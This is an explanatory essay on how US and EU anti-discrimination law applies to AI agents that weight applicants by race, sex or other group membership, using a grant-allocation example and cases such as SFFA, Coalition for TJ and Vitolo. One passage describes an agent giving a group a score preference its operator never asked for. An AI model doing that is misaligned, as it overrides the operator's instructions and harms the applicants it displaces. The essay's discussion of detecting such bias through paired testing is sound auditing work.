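# How anti-discrimination law limits AI agents that weight people by race, sex or other group membership

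## What group-sensitive weighting is and which laws apply to it

Anti-discrimination law limits how governments, employers, lenders, landlords and others may treat people according to characteristics such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. A characteristic on which a given law restricts unequal treatment is a protected attribute, and protected attributes differ from one law to another. Group-sensitive weighting is any method by which a person's protected attribute changes the score, rank or share they receive. Officials and employers used such methods, including quotas and extra points on entrance exams, long before computers. Software and, more recently, AI agents have taken over much of the scoring. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, with tools and little supervision. It may weight people by group because someone instructed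 it to, or without anyone having decided that it should.

### One hundred grants, four hundred applicants

An agent has 100 equal grants to hand out. It reads 400 applications, scores each from 0 to 100 for need, and pays the 100 highest scorers. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B, which differ in some protected attribute. Ninety-six applicants score 76 or more, and 296 score 65 or less. That leaves four grants for the eight people in between. The table shows who gets them, first on the plain scores and then after the agent adds 5 points to the score of every member of group B.

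| Group | Plain score | Grant? | Score with bonus | Grant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | yes | 75 | yes |
| B | 74 | yes | 79 | yes |
| A | 73 | yes | 73 | no |
| A | 72 | yes | 72 | no |
| B | 71 | no | 76 | yes |
| A | 70 | no | 70 | no |
| B | 69 | no | 74 | yes |
| B | 66 | no | 71 | no |

The group B applicants on 71 and 69 rise above the cutoff, and the group A applicants on 73 and 72 drop below it. Because there are only 100 grants, each applicant the bonus lifts above the cutoff displaces exactly one other. The outcome is the same for the other 396 applicants, including the group B applicant on 66, for whom five extra points are not enough to get a grant. The number of grants that go to different people depends on how many applicants score near the cutoff, so a small bonus can decide a large share of the grants when scores are close together.

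### Five ways to weight

The *fixed bonus* in the table is the simplest variant. A *separate cut-off for each group* is often arithmetically equivalent. If the programme leaves the scores unchanged and requires 74 from group A and 69 from group B, the same hundred people win. The two methods differ when the programme fixes the number of grants per group instead of the gap in points. If each group gets 50 grants, the gap between the cut-offs depends on who applies.

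A *tie-breaker* uses the attribute only to choose between applicants with equal scores. It matters less the more finely the agent scores. If 400 applicants get whole-number scores from 0 to 100, about four share each score on average, so a tie at the cutoff is likely (the table leaves ties out for simplicity). Scoring to two decimal places would produce hardly any ties.

Another form is a *correction made while building the model*. Suppose the developer compares old scores with what applicants turned out to need and finds that the model underrates group B by five points on average. A model can pick up such an error from the decisions it is trained on. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s from its own past admissions. The program reproduced the selectors'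 bias against women and people with an immigrant background. The grant developer could reweight the training data until the gap closes. The finished model never receives the attribute, and two applicants with identical files get identical scores, but the developer needed data on group membership to make the correction. Where the attribute is race, this is race-aware design, which means using data on race while building or testing a model, whether or not the finished model receives race as an input.

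The last variant is a *preference nobody asked for*. The operator's instructions mention only need, but the agent scores members of one group a few points higher than equally needy members of the other. Researchers have found such preferences in language models. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), an audit of the fairness criteria that models appeal to when they judge allocations, warns that a criterion that is opaque or changes with a prompt's wording can shape outcomes without the operator intending it.

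Apart from the tie-breaker, any of these could produce the same 100 names. Their legal position still differs, because it depends heavily on how the attribute came to affect the result.

### Treatment and impact

US law recognizes two theories of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination based on a protected attribute. Someone who adds 5 points for group B to help its members is still treating people differently because of the attribute, so the intent need not be malicious. Disparate impact requires no proof of intent and covers a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without adequate justification.

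An unequal outcome is not enough to establish unlawful disparate impact. Chien and colleagues point out that technical work often equates disparate impact with unequal outcomes, and disparate treatment with the presence of a protected variable in the model. In the grant example, 60 of the 200 people in group A and 40 of the 200 in group B win on plain scores, so the success rates are 30% and 20%, and group B's rate is two thirds of group A's. For hiring, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has used a rule of thumb that a ratio below four fifths suggests a substantial difference. A ratio that low does not settle the matter, because the parties can still argue about the reasons for the practice. Under Title VII, the main federal employment statute, as set out in the U.S. Code, the challenger must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that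 the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the challenger can win by pointing to a suitable alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination under the same statute. Giving one group a bonus to repair a disparity is itself disparate treatment, so the defence does not cover it. Five bonus points for group B would shift the count to 58 and 42, which raises the ratio only to about 0.72.

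The European Union's counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone else in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Motive is irrelevant, and direct discrimination is generally lawful only under an exception written into the legislation. One such exception is positive action, the EU term for measures that favour a disadvantaged group to achieve equality in practice. Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

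The difference over motive matters most when nobody intended the preference. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, raises the question of whose intent should count when an AI system discriminates: that of the people whose decisions make up the training data, the developers who selected it, or the users. The problem is acute under the US Constitution because the Supreme Court requires proof that a government acted "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. An operator who never wanted the preference can readily defend itself on that ground. In the EU, that defense is irrelevant if the claimant can show that the attribute affected the score. On paper, an accidental preference therefore fits the EU concept of direct discrimination more easily than the US concept of disparate treatment.

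### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Removing group membership from the applications does not stop an agent from weighting people by group, because proxies remain. A proxy is a neutral-looking feature, such as a postcode or a name, that carries information about a protected attribute.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that may not refuse loans on the basis of marital status. Its model instead uses whether applicants changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold, and each variable explains half the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it explains all the variation and the other two variables lose their predictive power. They had been proxies for divorce, so the model was relying on marital status indirectly even when that variable was left out. Real proxies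 are rarely this perfect, and they are harder to judge because a postcode, for example, may indicate need as well as ethnicity. Fagan would remove a proxy whenever the model is just as accurate without it, which leaves open how much accuracy to give up in other cases.

The text of a résumé can contain proxies that a language model uses to infer group membership. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés, without names, to suggest four ethnicities and two genders in Singapore, and tested 18 language models on them. The languages listed were enough for the models to infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities revealed gender. Deleting the languages too may not prevent this. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested something close to that, using 620 résumés with the same language entries across all variants, and still found an overall recovery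 rate of 0.757 from the unstructured text.

A model that can infer someone's group membership doesn't necessarily use it, but deleting explicit references to the group can't rule out its influence. For example, a grant application might mention a church choir, a district and a childhood spent translating for the applicant's parents. An agent could infer group membership from these details, and much of this information may also be relevant to need.

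### Who must obey which law

No single statute covers all group-sensitive weighting. In the US, the Constitution restricts discrimination by governments, and civil rights statutes extend the restrictions to private parties. The EU has equality rules and separate laws on data and on automated decision-making, meaning decisions about people made wholly or largely by software.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it restricts |
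|---|---|---|
| US Constitution (equal protection) | Federal, state and local governments | Intentional discrimination |
| Title VI, Civil Rights Act | Recipients of federal money | Discrimination by race, colour or national origin |
| Title VII, Civil Rights Act | Employers, employment agencies, unions | Disparate treatment and impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin |
| Section 1981 | Anyone who makes contracts, private parties included | Intentional race discrimination in making and enforcing them |
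| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditors | Discrimination in credit by race, religion, sex, marital status, age and more |
| Fair Housing Act | Landlords, sellers, mortgage lenders and others in the housing market | Discrimination in housing by race, religion, sex, family status, disability and more |
| EU equality directives | Public bodies and private firms, through national law | Direct and indirect discrimination at work; also in goods and services for race and sex |
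| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law | Discrimination on any ground |
| GDPR (data protection) | Organisations that process personal data | Use of sensitive data; significant decisions based solely on automated processing |
| AI Act | Developers and users of AI systems | High-risk uses, through duties on data, risk management and human oversight |

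When a US government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. Separate US statutes cover age and disability at work. In Title VII, "national origin" means ancestry, not citizenship. The EU's race directive also does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, although free-movement law separately protects EU citizens.

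Whether credit law prohibits disparate impact is unsettled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) note that this changes the agency's position but doesn't resolve what the statute itself prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the statute to cover disparate impact. They also note that lending law is unusual in letting regulators inspect a lender even when they suspect nothing. The employment commission depends almost entirely on complaints, which applicants who never learn their scores are unlikely to file.

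The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also added Article 4a, which is more relevant to the correction variant. It lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The article does not require anyone to look for bias outside the high-risk category. Being allowed to use the data also does not mean that the corrected scores comply with the equality directives. The GDPR may change too, but in October 2026 the Council had only agreed its position, according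 to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### What an agent changes

Lenders have dealt with proxies in scoring models for decades, and AI agents disrupt their routine for doing so. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people across the US lending field, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Firms check a model's input variables one at a time for protected attributes and close correlates of them. Some sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. Red variables may not enter a model, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit.

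That routine needs a fixed list of inputs, which an agent doesn't have. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies the use of external tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. The grant agent might open an attached letter for one applicant, search the web for the next and look up the address of a third. Each step can bring in a proxy that no reviewer has seen, and the three applicants will not have been assessed in the same way.

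An AI agent's tasks are not known in advance. A lender builds a credit model to score credit, but an operator who uses an agent for grants this month can ask it to shortlist interns the next. According to Nannini and colleagues, a company that sells a general-purpose agent platform has two options. It can exclude uses such as employment and credit, by contract and by technical means, or it can design for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger. In their survey of EU law, an agent that screens CVs counts as high-risk under the AI Act and also falls under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, while an agent with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties under the AI Act.

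One deployment can also fall under several laws at once, and which laws apply can change even when the agent runs the same prompt and adds the same five points. If an American city runs the grant programme with federal money, both the Constitution and Title VI apply. If the grants are places in the city's own apprenticeship scheme, Title VII also applies, and if recipients must repay the money, so does the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Constitution doesn't apply to a private foundation, but Section 1981 does when the terms of the grant amount to a contract.

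## The US Supreme Court's ruling against race-conscious admissions

If an American city runs the grant programme and groups A and B are racial groups, the main precedent on the five extra points is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA), which the US Supreme Court decided in 2023. The Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina (UNC) had acted unlawfully by preferring applicants of some races over others. Neither university used a method as crude as a fixed bonus. Since 1978 universities had been allowed to give race some weight in certain forms, and both had designed their admissions around those limits.

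### Strict scrutiny

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Courts ask only whether the government had a rational basis for most official classifications, but they apply strict scrutiny to racial ones. Anderson (2024) explains strict scrutiny for members of the US Congress in *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education*.

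A court first asks whether the government has treated people differently by race. A rule that mentions race automatically counts as different treatment, even if officials mean to help a disadvantaged group. Other rules can count too if officials adopted them for a racially discriminatory purpose.

The government must then show a compelling interest. The Court has accepted very few: remedying specific past discrimination, preventing racial violence in prisons and, until 2023, securing the educational benefits of a diverse student body.

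A government that has a compelling interest must also show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that interest. In admissions, this meant assessing applicants individually, seriously considering methods that ignore race, avoiding undue harm to other applicants and planning for the preference to end. The government must show both the interest and the tailoring to win, and it nearly always loses. The test for treating people differently by sex is less demanding, and for age the government needs only a rational basis.

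### A quota, 20 points and a "plus"

In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), a rejected white applicant sued a medical school that reserved 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants. Four justices found the scheme unlawful under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money, and four would have upheld it. Justice Lewis Powell, writing only for himself, cast the deciding vote against the set-aside. He did not accept the school's aims of countering discrimination in society and supplying doctors to underserved communities as justifications for it. But he accepted student diversity as a compelling interest, and thought a university could count race in an applicant's favour alongside other qualities.

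The Court returned to the question in 2003 with two cases about the University of Michigan. *Gratz v. Bollinger* concerned its undergraduate admissions, which scored applicants on a 150-point scale. According to *The Goose and the Gander* (Salib and Krishnamurthi, 2023), a score above 100 usually meant admission and a score below 75 usually meant rejection. Applicants from underrepresented minorities got 20 points, as many as recruited athletes and twice as many as Michigan residents. The system was not a quota, because applicants of any race could compete for every place. The Court still struck it down, because every such minority applicant received the 20 points automatically and the points would decide the outcome for many of them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but objected mainly to the size of the bonus, which exceeded what applicants could earn for leadership or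 service.

The university's law school also preferred minority applicants, hoping to enrol a "critical mass" of them. Its staff read each file as a whole and assigned no points. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, O'Connor wrote the majority opinion upholding this approach, which treated race as one "plus" among many.

A plus is hard to distinguish from points, because a preference has an effect only if it sometimes changes a decision, and to do that it must outweigh something else. Salib and Krishnamurthi conclude that the law school won because its obscure process left no record of when race had been decisive. That conclusion goes a little too far, because someone who reads whole files can let race matter a great deal in one and not at all in another, which a fixed bonus can't do. But nobody could check whether the law school's readers worked that way.

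Harvard's process was similarly hard to inspect. Staff could consider race when they gave applicants an overall rating, when they gave "tips" for qualities that are hard to quantify, and during a final round of cuts called the lop. For the lop, they had four facts about each candidate: family ties to Harvard, recruitment as an athlete, eligibility for financial aid, and race. Harvard agreed that race was decisive for some admitted students but kept no record of which ones.

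### Why both universities lost

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, did not formally overrule *Grutter*. He concluded that both programmes failed the test it had set.

The universities hoped that diversity would produce better leaders and help students of different races understand one another. Roberts considered these goals worthy but thought courts could not measure them and so could not tell when the universities had reached them. He also found the racial categories a poor fit for the goals. They grouped all Asian applicants together, so a university with plenty of East Asian students might overlook a shortage of South Asian ones. They also seemed to leave out Middle Eastern applicants.

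Roberts next objected that race counted against some applicants. Admissions are "zero-sum", he wrote, so a benefit to some applicants comes at the expense of the rest. The same is true of the five-point bonus in the grant example. In a footnote, the majority cited admission rates at UNC from the challengers' expert, who had sorted applicants into ten equal groups by academic record.

| Academic decile at UNC | Black applicants | White applicants | Asian American applicants |
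|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | over 80% | under 70% | under 70% |
| Second highest | 83% | 58% | 47% |
| Third highest | 77% | 48% | 34% |

At Harvard, according to the footnote, a Black applicant in the fourth-lowest academic decile had a 12.8% chance of admission, about the same as the 12.7% chance for an Asian American applicant in the top decile. Academic deciles leave out essays, recommendations and much else that admissions staff considered, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of race. They are still large, and Harvard had conceded that race decided some cases.

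The majority also found that the universities relied on a stereotype, because valuing a student's race for the viewpoint it brings assumes that people of one race tend to think alike. Finally, neither programme had an end point. In *Grutter*, O'Connor had expected racial preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years, but 20 years later the universities could offer neither a date nor a benchmark for stopping. Anderson notes that the majority also distrusted how little each group's share of admissions varied from year to year, because this resembled racial balancing.

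Three justices dissented. Ketanji Brown Jackson took part only in the UNC case because she had served on one of Harvard's governing boards, The Harvard Crimson reported. She wrote that among the strongest in-state applicants, UNC had admitted 65 of 67 Black candidates (97%) and 1,118 of 1,139 Asian candidates (98%). This comparison is less informative than the majority's table because a preference can hardly show among applicants who are almost all admitted. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that years of litigation had not produced one example of a student who got in on "race alone", but race can be decisive without being the only factor.

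The dissents' strongest reply is that ignoring race can preserve an advantage that racial exclusion created. Jackson imagined two applicants whose families had both lived in North Carolina since UNC's founding in 1789. The white applicant would be the seventh generation of his family to graduate from UNC. The Black applicant would be the first, because UNC had long excluded people like his ancestors. If UNC may credit the white applicant's family connection but not consider why the Black applicant has none, it preserves the white applicant's advantage. Feingold, in *Affirmative Action After SFFA*, argues that the universities weakened their own case by saying little about such advantages. The majority did not deny the history, but said that discrimination by society at large doesn't justify racial preferences and that an applicant may describe what he or she has personally experienced.

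### Federal money and the open questions

Harvard is private, so the Fourteenth Amendment doesn't bind it. It lost under Title VI because it accepts federal money, and the Court reads Title VI as prohibiting the same racial classifications as the Constitution. Title VI would also apply to a private foundation that hands out federal funds through the grant agent. Justice Neil Gorsuch would go further and read Title VI as prohibiting all intentional racial preferences, even those that could survive strict scrutiny, according to Jenner & Block's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Race-Conscious Admissions Programs*. A separate statute, Title VII, covers employers. Courts had already applied strict scrutiny to racial preferences in relief grants before SFFA.

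The majority expressly left military academies out of its ruling because they might have distinct interests in diversity. In 2025 the Defense Department ordered the academies to stop considering race, so their exclusion from the ruling now matters much less in practice. Feingold thinks other institutions could claim distinct interests too, such as medical schools, and cites evidence that Black patients fare better with Black doctors. Medical schools would have to overcome Powell's opinion in *Bakke*, which rejected a similar argument about medical care, though Powell had much less research to consider.

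An institution can still use race-conscious remedies for its own past discrimination, but under *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989) it needs a "strong basis in evidence" that remedial action is necessary. UNC excluded Black students until a court order in 1955 and resisted federal desegregation efforts for decades afterwards, but it chose not to make this argument. A city that could show its own officials had cheated group B applicants in earlier grant rounds would have a better case than one that pointed to unequal wealth, though it would still have to fit the remedy to that wrong.

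### Neutral criteria that change the racial balance

After SFFA, a government that wants a different racial mix might drop race from the formula and choose other criteria that produce a similar result. The most important question the ruling left open is whether this is lawful. For software, that question arises whenever someone picks an input with its effect on racial groups in mind.

The best-known dispute concerns Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology (TJ), a selective public school in Virginia. Alito (2024), in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, writes that the school relied heavily on standardised tests until 2020, and that Asian Americans usually received 65% to 75% of its offers. The school board then dropped the tests and reserved about 450 of 550 places for local middle schools in proportion to their size. For the other places, staff considered grades,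 essays and "experience factors" such as eligibility for free or cheaper school meals. The policy doesn't use race, but Asian Americans' share of offers fell to 54%. Black students' share rose from under 3% to 7.9%, and Hispanic students' share rose from 3.3% to 11.3%.

A parents' group, the Coalition for TJ, sued and won in the trial court, which relied partly on messages in which officials discussed the school's racial make-up. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed. It reasoned that the policy did not disadvantage Asian American applicants as a group, because their share of offers was still larger than their share of applications.

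The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in 2024, and Justice Samuel Alito dissented from the refusal. He imagined a district where 15% of students are Black but 10 of the 12 basketball players are. The principal wants more white players, so the coach removes five Black players using a rule that doesn't mention race. The five who remain make up 42% of the team. Alito argued that under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, the removed players would have no claim, because Black students are still overrepresented.

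The example is effective because the motive is blatant, but it doesn't explain why the previous policy should be the standard of comparison. *Race-Neutrality, Baselines, and Ideological Jujitsu After Students for Fair Admissions*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, defends the Fourth Circuit on this point. Courts applying the discrimination statutes usually compare a group's results with its share of applicants or of the population, and nobody has a right to keep last year's test in use.

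The article also distinguishes between wanting to include one group and wanting to harm another. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court repeatedly described the forbidden purpose as "invidious". Sonja Starr, a law professor whose work the article discusses, argues that precedent requires governments to use colour-blind means but lets them pursue racial diversity as an end. Another scholar, Deborah Hellman, would separate the rule against racial classifications from the rule against neutral measures that officials adopt to cause harm. Opponents of affirmative action once took a similar position when they recommended "percentage plans", which guarantee state university places to the top students at every high school, as a race-neutral way to achieve diversity.

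Others see discrimination by proxy, a phrase used by the Pacific Legal Foundation, whose lawyers represent parents in several of these cases. When places are limited, planning to admit more of one group means planning to admit fewer of another, and SFFA makes it hard to dismiss that reduction as a side effect. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, warns that the Fourth Circuit's approach would permit deliberate discrimination against Asians and other minorities. (His wife was one of the lawyers for the TJ parents.) This side has the stronger argument about group averages, because an applicant whom officials deliberately excluded because of race is no better off if other members of the group did well. It is less clear that every effort to widen access counts as deliberate exclusion, and the percentage plans are hard to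 reconcile with that view.

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court took up part of the dispute by agreeing to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, with argument expected in the following months, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). Students qualify for a lottery through their grades and their test scores, and the county compares the test scores only with those of students at similarly poor or affluent schools. The Association for Education Fairness, the parents' group that brought the case, states in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that students at the most affluent schools needed a mathematics score at the district's 93rd percentile to qualify, while those at the poorest needed only the 60th. Asian American students are concentrated at the more affluent schools.

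The Court will decide whether challengers must show that a policy harmed their group as a whole before judges consider evidence of intent. The Association for Education Fairness says the First and Fourth Circuits require this and compare the group's share of places with its share of applicants, while the Second and Third Circuits accept evidence of harm to particular people. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the Montgomery County Board of Education argues that the circuits do not really conflict because all four require some proof of both intent and impact. The Board also says the county adopted the lottery because the pandemic ruled out an in-person exam.

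The outcome of a case about the grants could depend on this disagreement. Suppose the city gives the five points to certain postcodes instead of to group B, the same 100 people win, and an official writes in an email that the purpose was to move grants from group A to group B. Group A has half the applicants and still gets 58 of the 100 grants. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, as the parents describe it, those 58 grants would defeat the claim regardless of the email. In the Second Circuit, the two group A applicants who lost their grants could argue that the city excluded them because of their race.

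### What the ruling means for the five kinds of weighting

For a city or a recipient of federal money, an openly racial *fixed bonus* is almost certainly unlawful unless it remedies specific past discrimination. Five points out of 100 is a smaller bonus than Michigan's 20 out of 150. The difference might have mattered to O'Connor in 2003, but it doesn't answer the majority's objections in SFFA. Two people still lose grants because of their race, and the city still has to name a measurable goal and a stopping point.

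Separate cut-offs of 74 and 69 have the same effect as the bonus and would fail for the same reasons. If the city instead reserves 50 grants for each group, it has a quota like the one in *Bakke*, because applicants from the two groups no longer compete for the same grants.

A racial tie-breaker determines the outcome every time the city uses it, even though it sounds more modest. Salib and Krishnamurthi suspected that a consistent tie-breaker was already unlawful under *Gratz*. It is even harder to defend after *SFFA*, since one of two equally needy people loses a grant because of race. The city would be safer breaking ties at random.

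A *correction made while building the model* is the hardest to classify, because the finished model never receives anyone's race. SFFA did not address this kind of correction, but the developer's reason for making it is likely to matter. Retraining the old model because it underestimated group B's need by five points makes the need score more accurate, while retraining it until each group gets half the grants aims at racial balance, whatever inputs the model uses. Harvard's committee saw racial statistics about its provisional choices. Salib and Krishnamurthi observe that a committee could use such figures either to increase diversity or to correct discrimination in its first round of votes, and that the Court did not rule out the second explanation. A developer who wants to rely on that explanation should have evidence of the scoring error from before the correction.

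The *preference nobody asked for* is difficult to challenge under the Constitution for a different reason, which is that intent is hard to prove. Harvard and UNC openly said that they considered race, but a city that told its agent to consider only need has made no such admission. Salib and Krishnamurthi read *Washington v. Davis* and *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) as preventing challengers from proving intentional discrimination by statistics alone. If the city discovers the preference and keeps using the agent, a court might infer that it wants the result, although knowing about the preference is different from using the agent because of it.

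### An agent's judgement and an applicant's experience

An agent that reads 400 letters and scores each one as a whole looks much like the Michigan law school. It follows no points table, and nobody can say in advance how much a particular detail will count. But the city can run a paired test on the agent, which nobody could do with an admissions committee. In this test, the city submits one application many times, changes only the applicant's race and compares the average scores.

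The results would show which Michigan programme the agent resembles more. If being in group B adds about five points to almost every application, the agent is in effect using the *Gratz* system, even if its written explanations never mention race. If it adds nothing to some applications and fifteen points to others, depending on what else they contain, the agent is closer to using race as a "plus" factor, as in *Grutter*. Before 2023, a university could have defended the second pattern. Today the distinction would matter mainly to a city with a valid remedial purpose, which would still have to show narrow tailoring. For everyone else, both patterns are evidence that race affects the score, and the agent's opacity offers much less protection than a committee's did.

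The Court did leave room for an agent to consider what applicants have lived through. Roberts wrote that universities may still take account of what applicants say about the effects of race on their lives, such as discrimination they suffered or inspiration they drew from it. But they must treat the applicant as an individual and may not use essays to recreate the preferences the Court prohibited. This distinction can be hard to apply. During the litigation, UNC gave the example of an applicant who moves from Vietnam to North Carolina and thrives in an unfamiliar setting. Salib and Krishnamurthi point out that the university never said whether a white immigrant from Vietnam would get the same credit.

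The city can test this by changing only the applicant's race and keeping the move and the achievement the same. If the score changes, the agent is giving weight to race as well as experience. The same test works for many hardships that affect need. Two applicants might each have lost six months' income after a manager forced them out, one because of race and the other because of a personal grudge. If the programme measures only financial need, the losses should count equally.

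Some letters can't be tested by changing only the writer's race. A letter about being the only Black family on a street, for example, makes no sense if the writer becomes white. The city can still add a detail that reveals race but describes no hardship, such as membership of a Black alumni association, to an otherwise unchanged application. The score for need should stay the same. The city could also have the agent list each applicant's losses and expenses first, then score only the list. This would remove many explicit references to race, but the list could still contain proxies for it, so the city would need to repeat the paired test on the new procedure.

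## Relief grants, medicines and kidneys allocated by race

Three American programmes are closer to the grant agent's task, which is to judge only need, than university admissions, where many reasons count. Congress put some restaurant owners ahead of others for pandemic relief, states rationed COVID-19 drugs with a points system, and hospitals used a formula that affected when kidney patients began to earn waiting time for a transplant. All three took race into account, but for different reasons. Race can help predict something that is hard to measure directly, such as the risk of severe illness. It can stand in for disadvantage, on the assumption that members of a group have generally had less. It can also help identify the people harmed by a particular wrong, which is the easiest of these uses to defend in court.

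### First in the queue for restaurant money

In 2021 Congress set aside nearly $29 billion for struggling restaurants. The Small Business Administration paid applicants in the order they applied, but for the first 21 days it paid only restaurants at least 51% owned by women, veterans or people who were "socially and economically disadvantaged". The agency presumed that Black, Hispanic and Native Americans and many Asian Americans were socially disadvantaged. Anyone else had to prove that discrimination had held them back in business to qualify as socially disadvantaged.

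Paying one group first strongly favors that group when money is short. If the grant agent paid every eligible applicant in group B first, all 100 grants could be gone before it considered anyone in group A.

Antonio Vitolo, who is white, owned a restaurant in equal shares with his Hispanic wife, so it fell just short of the 51% rule. He applied on the first day and sued when he had to wait. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. In *Vitolo v. Guzman*, Thapar (2021) accepted for the majority that a government may sometimes favour a race to remedy discrimination, but set three conditions. The government must identify a specific episode of past discrimination, have evidence that it was intentional, and have taken part in it, at least passively.

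The government cited testimony that 41% of Black-owned and 32% of Hispanic-owned small businesses had closed during the pandemic, compared with 22% of white-owned ones. Thapar thought too many factors could explain gaps across a whole economy. He accepted that an extreme disparity could suggest intent when a single decision-maker produced it, such as a city that does all the hiring. By that reasoning, a city's own record of past grants would be better evidence than national poverty figures.

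The majority also found that Congress had ignored obvious alternatives. If minority owners had trouble getting credit, Congress could have given priority to every owner who had been refused it or otherwise couldn't get it. If earlier relief had missed them, it could have put everyone who had received none first, since the agency already asked applicants about previous aid. The racial categories were also poorly drawn, since an owner with Pakistani ancestry got the presumption but one with Afghan ancestry did not.

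The court considered the priority for women separately, under the less demanding test for sex. The government needed an "exceedingly persuasive justification", meaning an important objective and a preference substantially related to it. The government offered statistics, such as a survey in which women had asked for 40% less than men on average under an earlier loan programme, but no proof that discrimination explained them. The law also favoured every restaurant owned by women, however well it was doing. The court rejected the priority for women but left the one for veterans in place.

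Judge Bernice Donald dissented, calling the 21-day priority a short and carefully targeted response to an extraordinary crisis and pointing out that the agency had already reserved the money Vitolo wanted. The decision was preliminary and the order protected only Vitolo's application, but the agency stopped prioritising applications by race, according to *Vitolo v. Guzman*, a case page by the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, which represented him.

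A racial presumption saves time because officials don't have to investigate each owner's history. That reason is weaker for an AI agent, which can quickly check 400 files for refused loans. The city could give five points to every applicant whom a bank turned down, regardless of group.

### Two points for race in Utah and Minnesota

Monoclonal antibodies could keep people with COVID-19 out of hospital, but in 2021 there were not enough infusions for everyone eligible, so Utah and Minnesota ranked patients by risk. The table combines the score in the Utah Crisis Standards of Care Workgroup's *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Monoclonal Antibody Allocation Guidelines* (2021) with one from the Minnesota Department of Health's *Ethical Framework* (2021) for rationing the same drugs.

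| Factor | Utah, September 2021 | Minnesota, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white race or Hispanic ethnicity (Minnesota: "BIPOC status") | 2 | 2 |
| Male | 1 | 0 |
| Age | 0.5 per decade, starting from 1 at ages 16–20 | 2 from age 65 |
| Diabetes | 2 | 2 |
| Obesity | 2 (BMI over 30) | 2 (BMI 35 or more) |
| Weakened immune system | 2 (if severe) | 4 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1 | 3 |
| Chronic lung disease | 1 | 3 (from age 55) |
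| Heart disease | 1 for each of three conditions | 2 (from age 55) |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 1 (from age 55) |
| Liver disease, stroke-related disease, neurologic disease | 1 each | 0 |
| New shortness of breath | 1 | 0 |
| Pregnancy | eligible without a score | 4 |
| Score needed | 5 if unvaccinated, 8.5 if vaccinated | 4 for priority |

In Utah, being Black or Hispanic added 2 points, as much as diabetes or forty years of age. An unvaccinated white woman of 45 with obesity scored 4.5 and did not qualify. An otherwise identical Black or Hispanic woman qualified with 6.5, and an otherwise identical white man qualified with 5.5 because being male added a point. Minnesota gave patients with fewer than 4 points the lowest priority but did not exclude them. It planned a weighted lottery if there was not enough medicine for those with 4 or more.

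Both states had medical evidence for the points. In an email published by the Washington Free Beacon (2021), Utah clinicians described an analysis of more than 100,000 infected residents. It found that people of colour were 35% to 50% more likely to be hospitalised, after adjusting for age, sex, symptoms, chronic conditions and geography. In Minnesota, university researchers studied 41,000 patient records and also found that race predicted poor outcomes independently of other factors. If those findings were right, a score without race would underestimate the average risk of patients of colour.

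The Utah score as a whole worked reasonably well. In a test on 5,976 patients, it ranked a patient who went to hospital above one who didn't about 80% of the time. This doesn't show how much the race points contributed. The committee admitted that nobody fully understood why race predicted severe illness, and suggested crowded housing, jobs that could not be done from home and poor access to care as possible reasons. The state could have asked patients about some of these directly.

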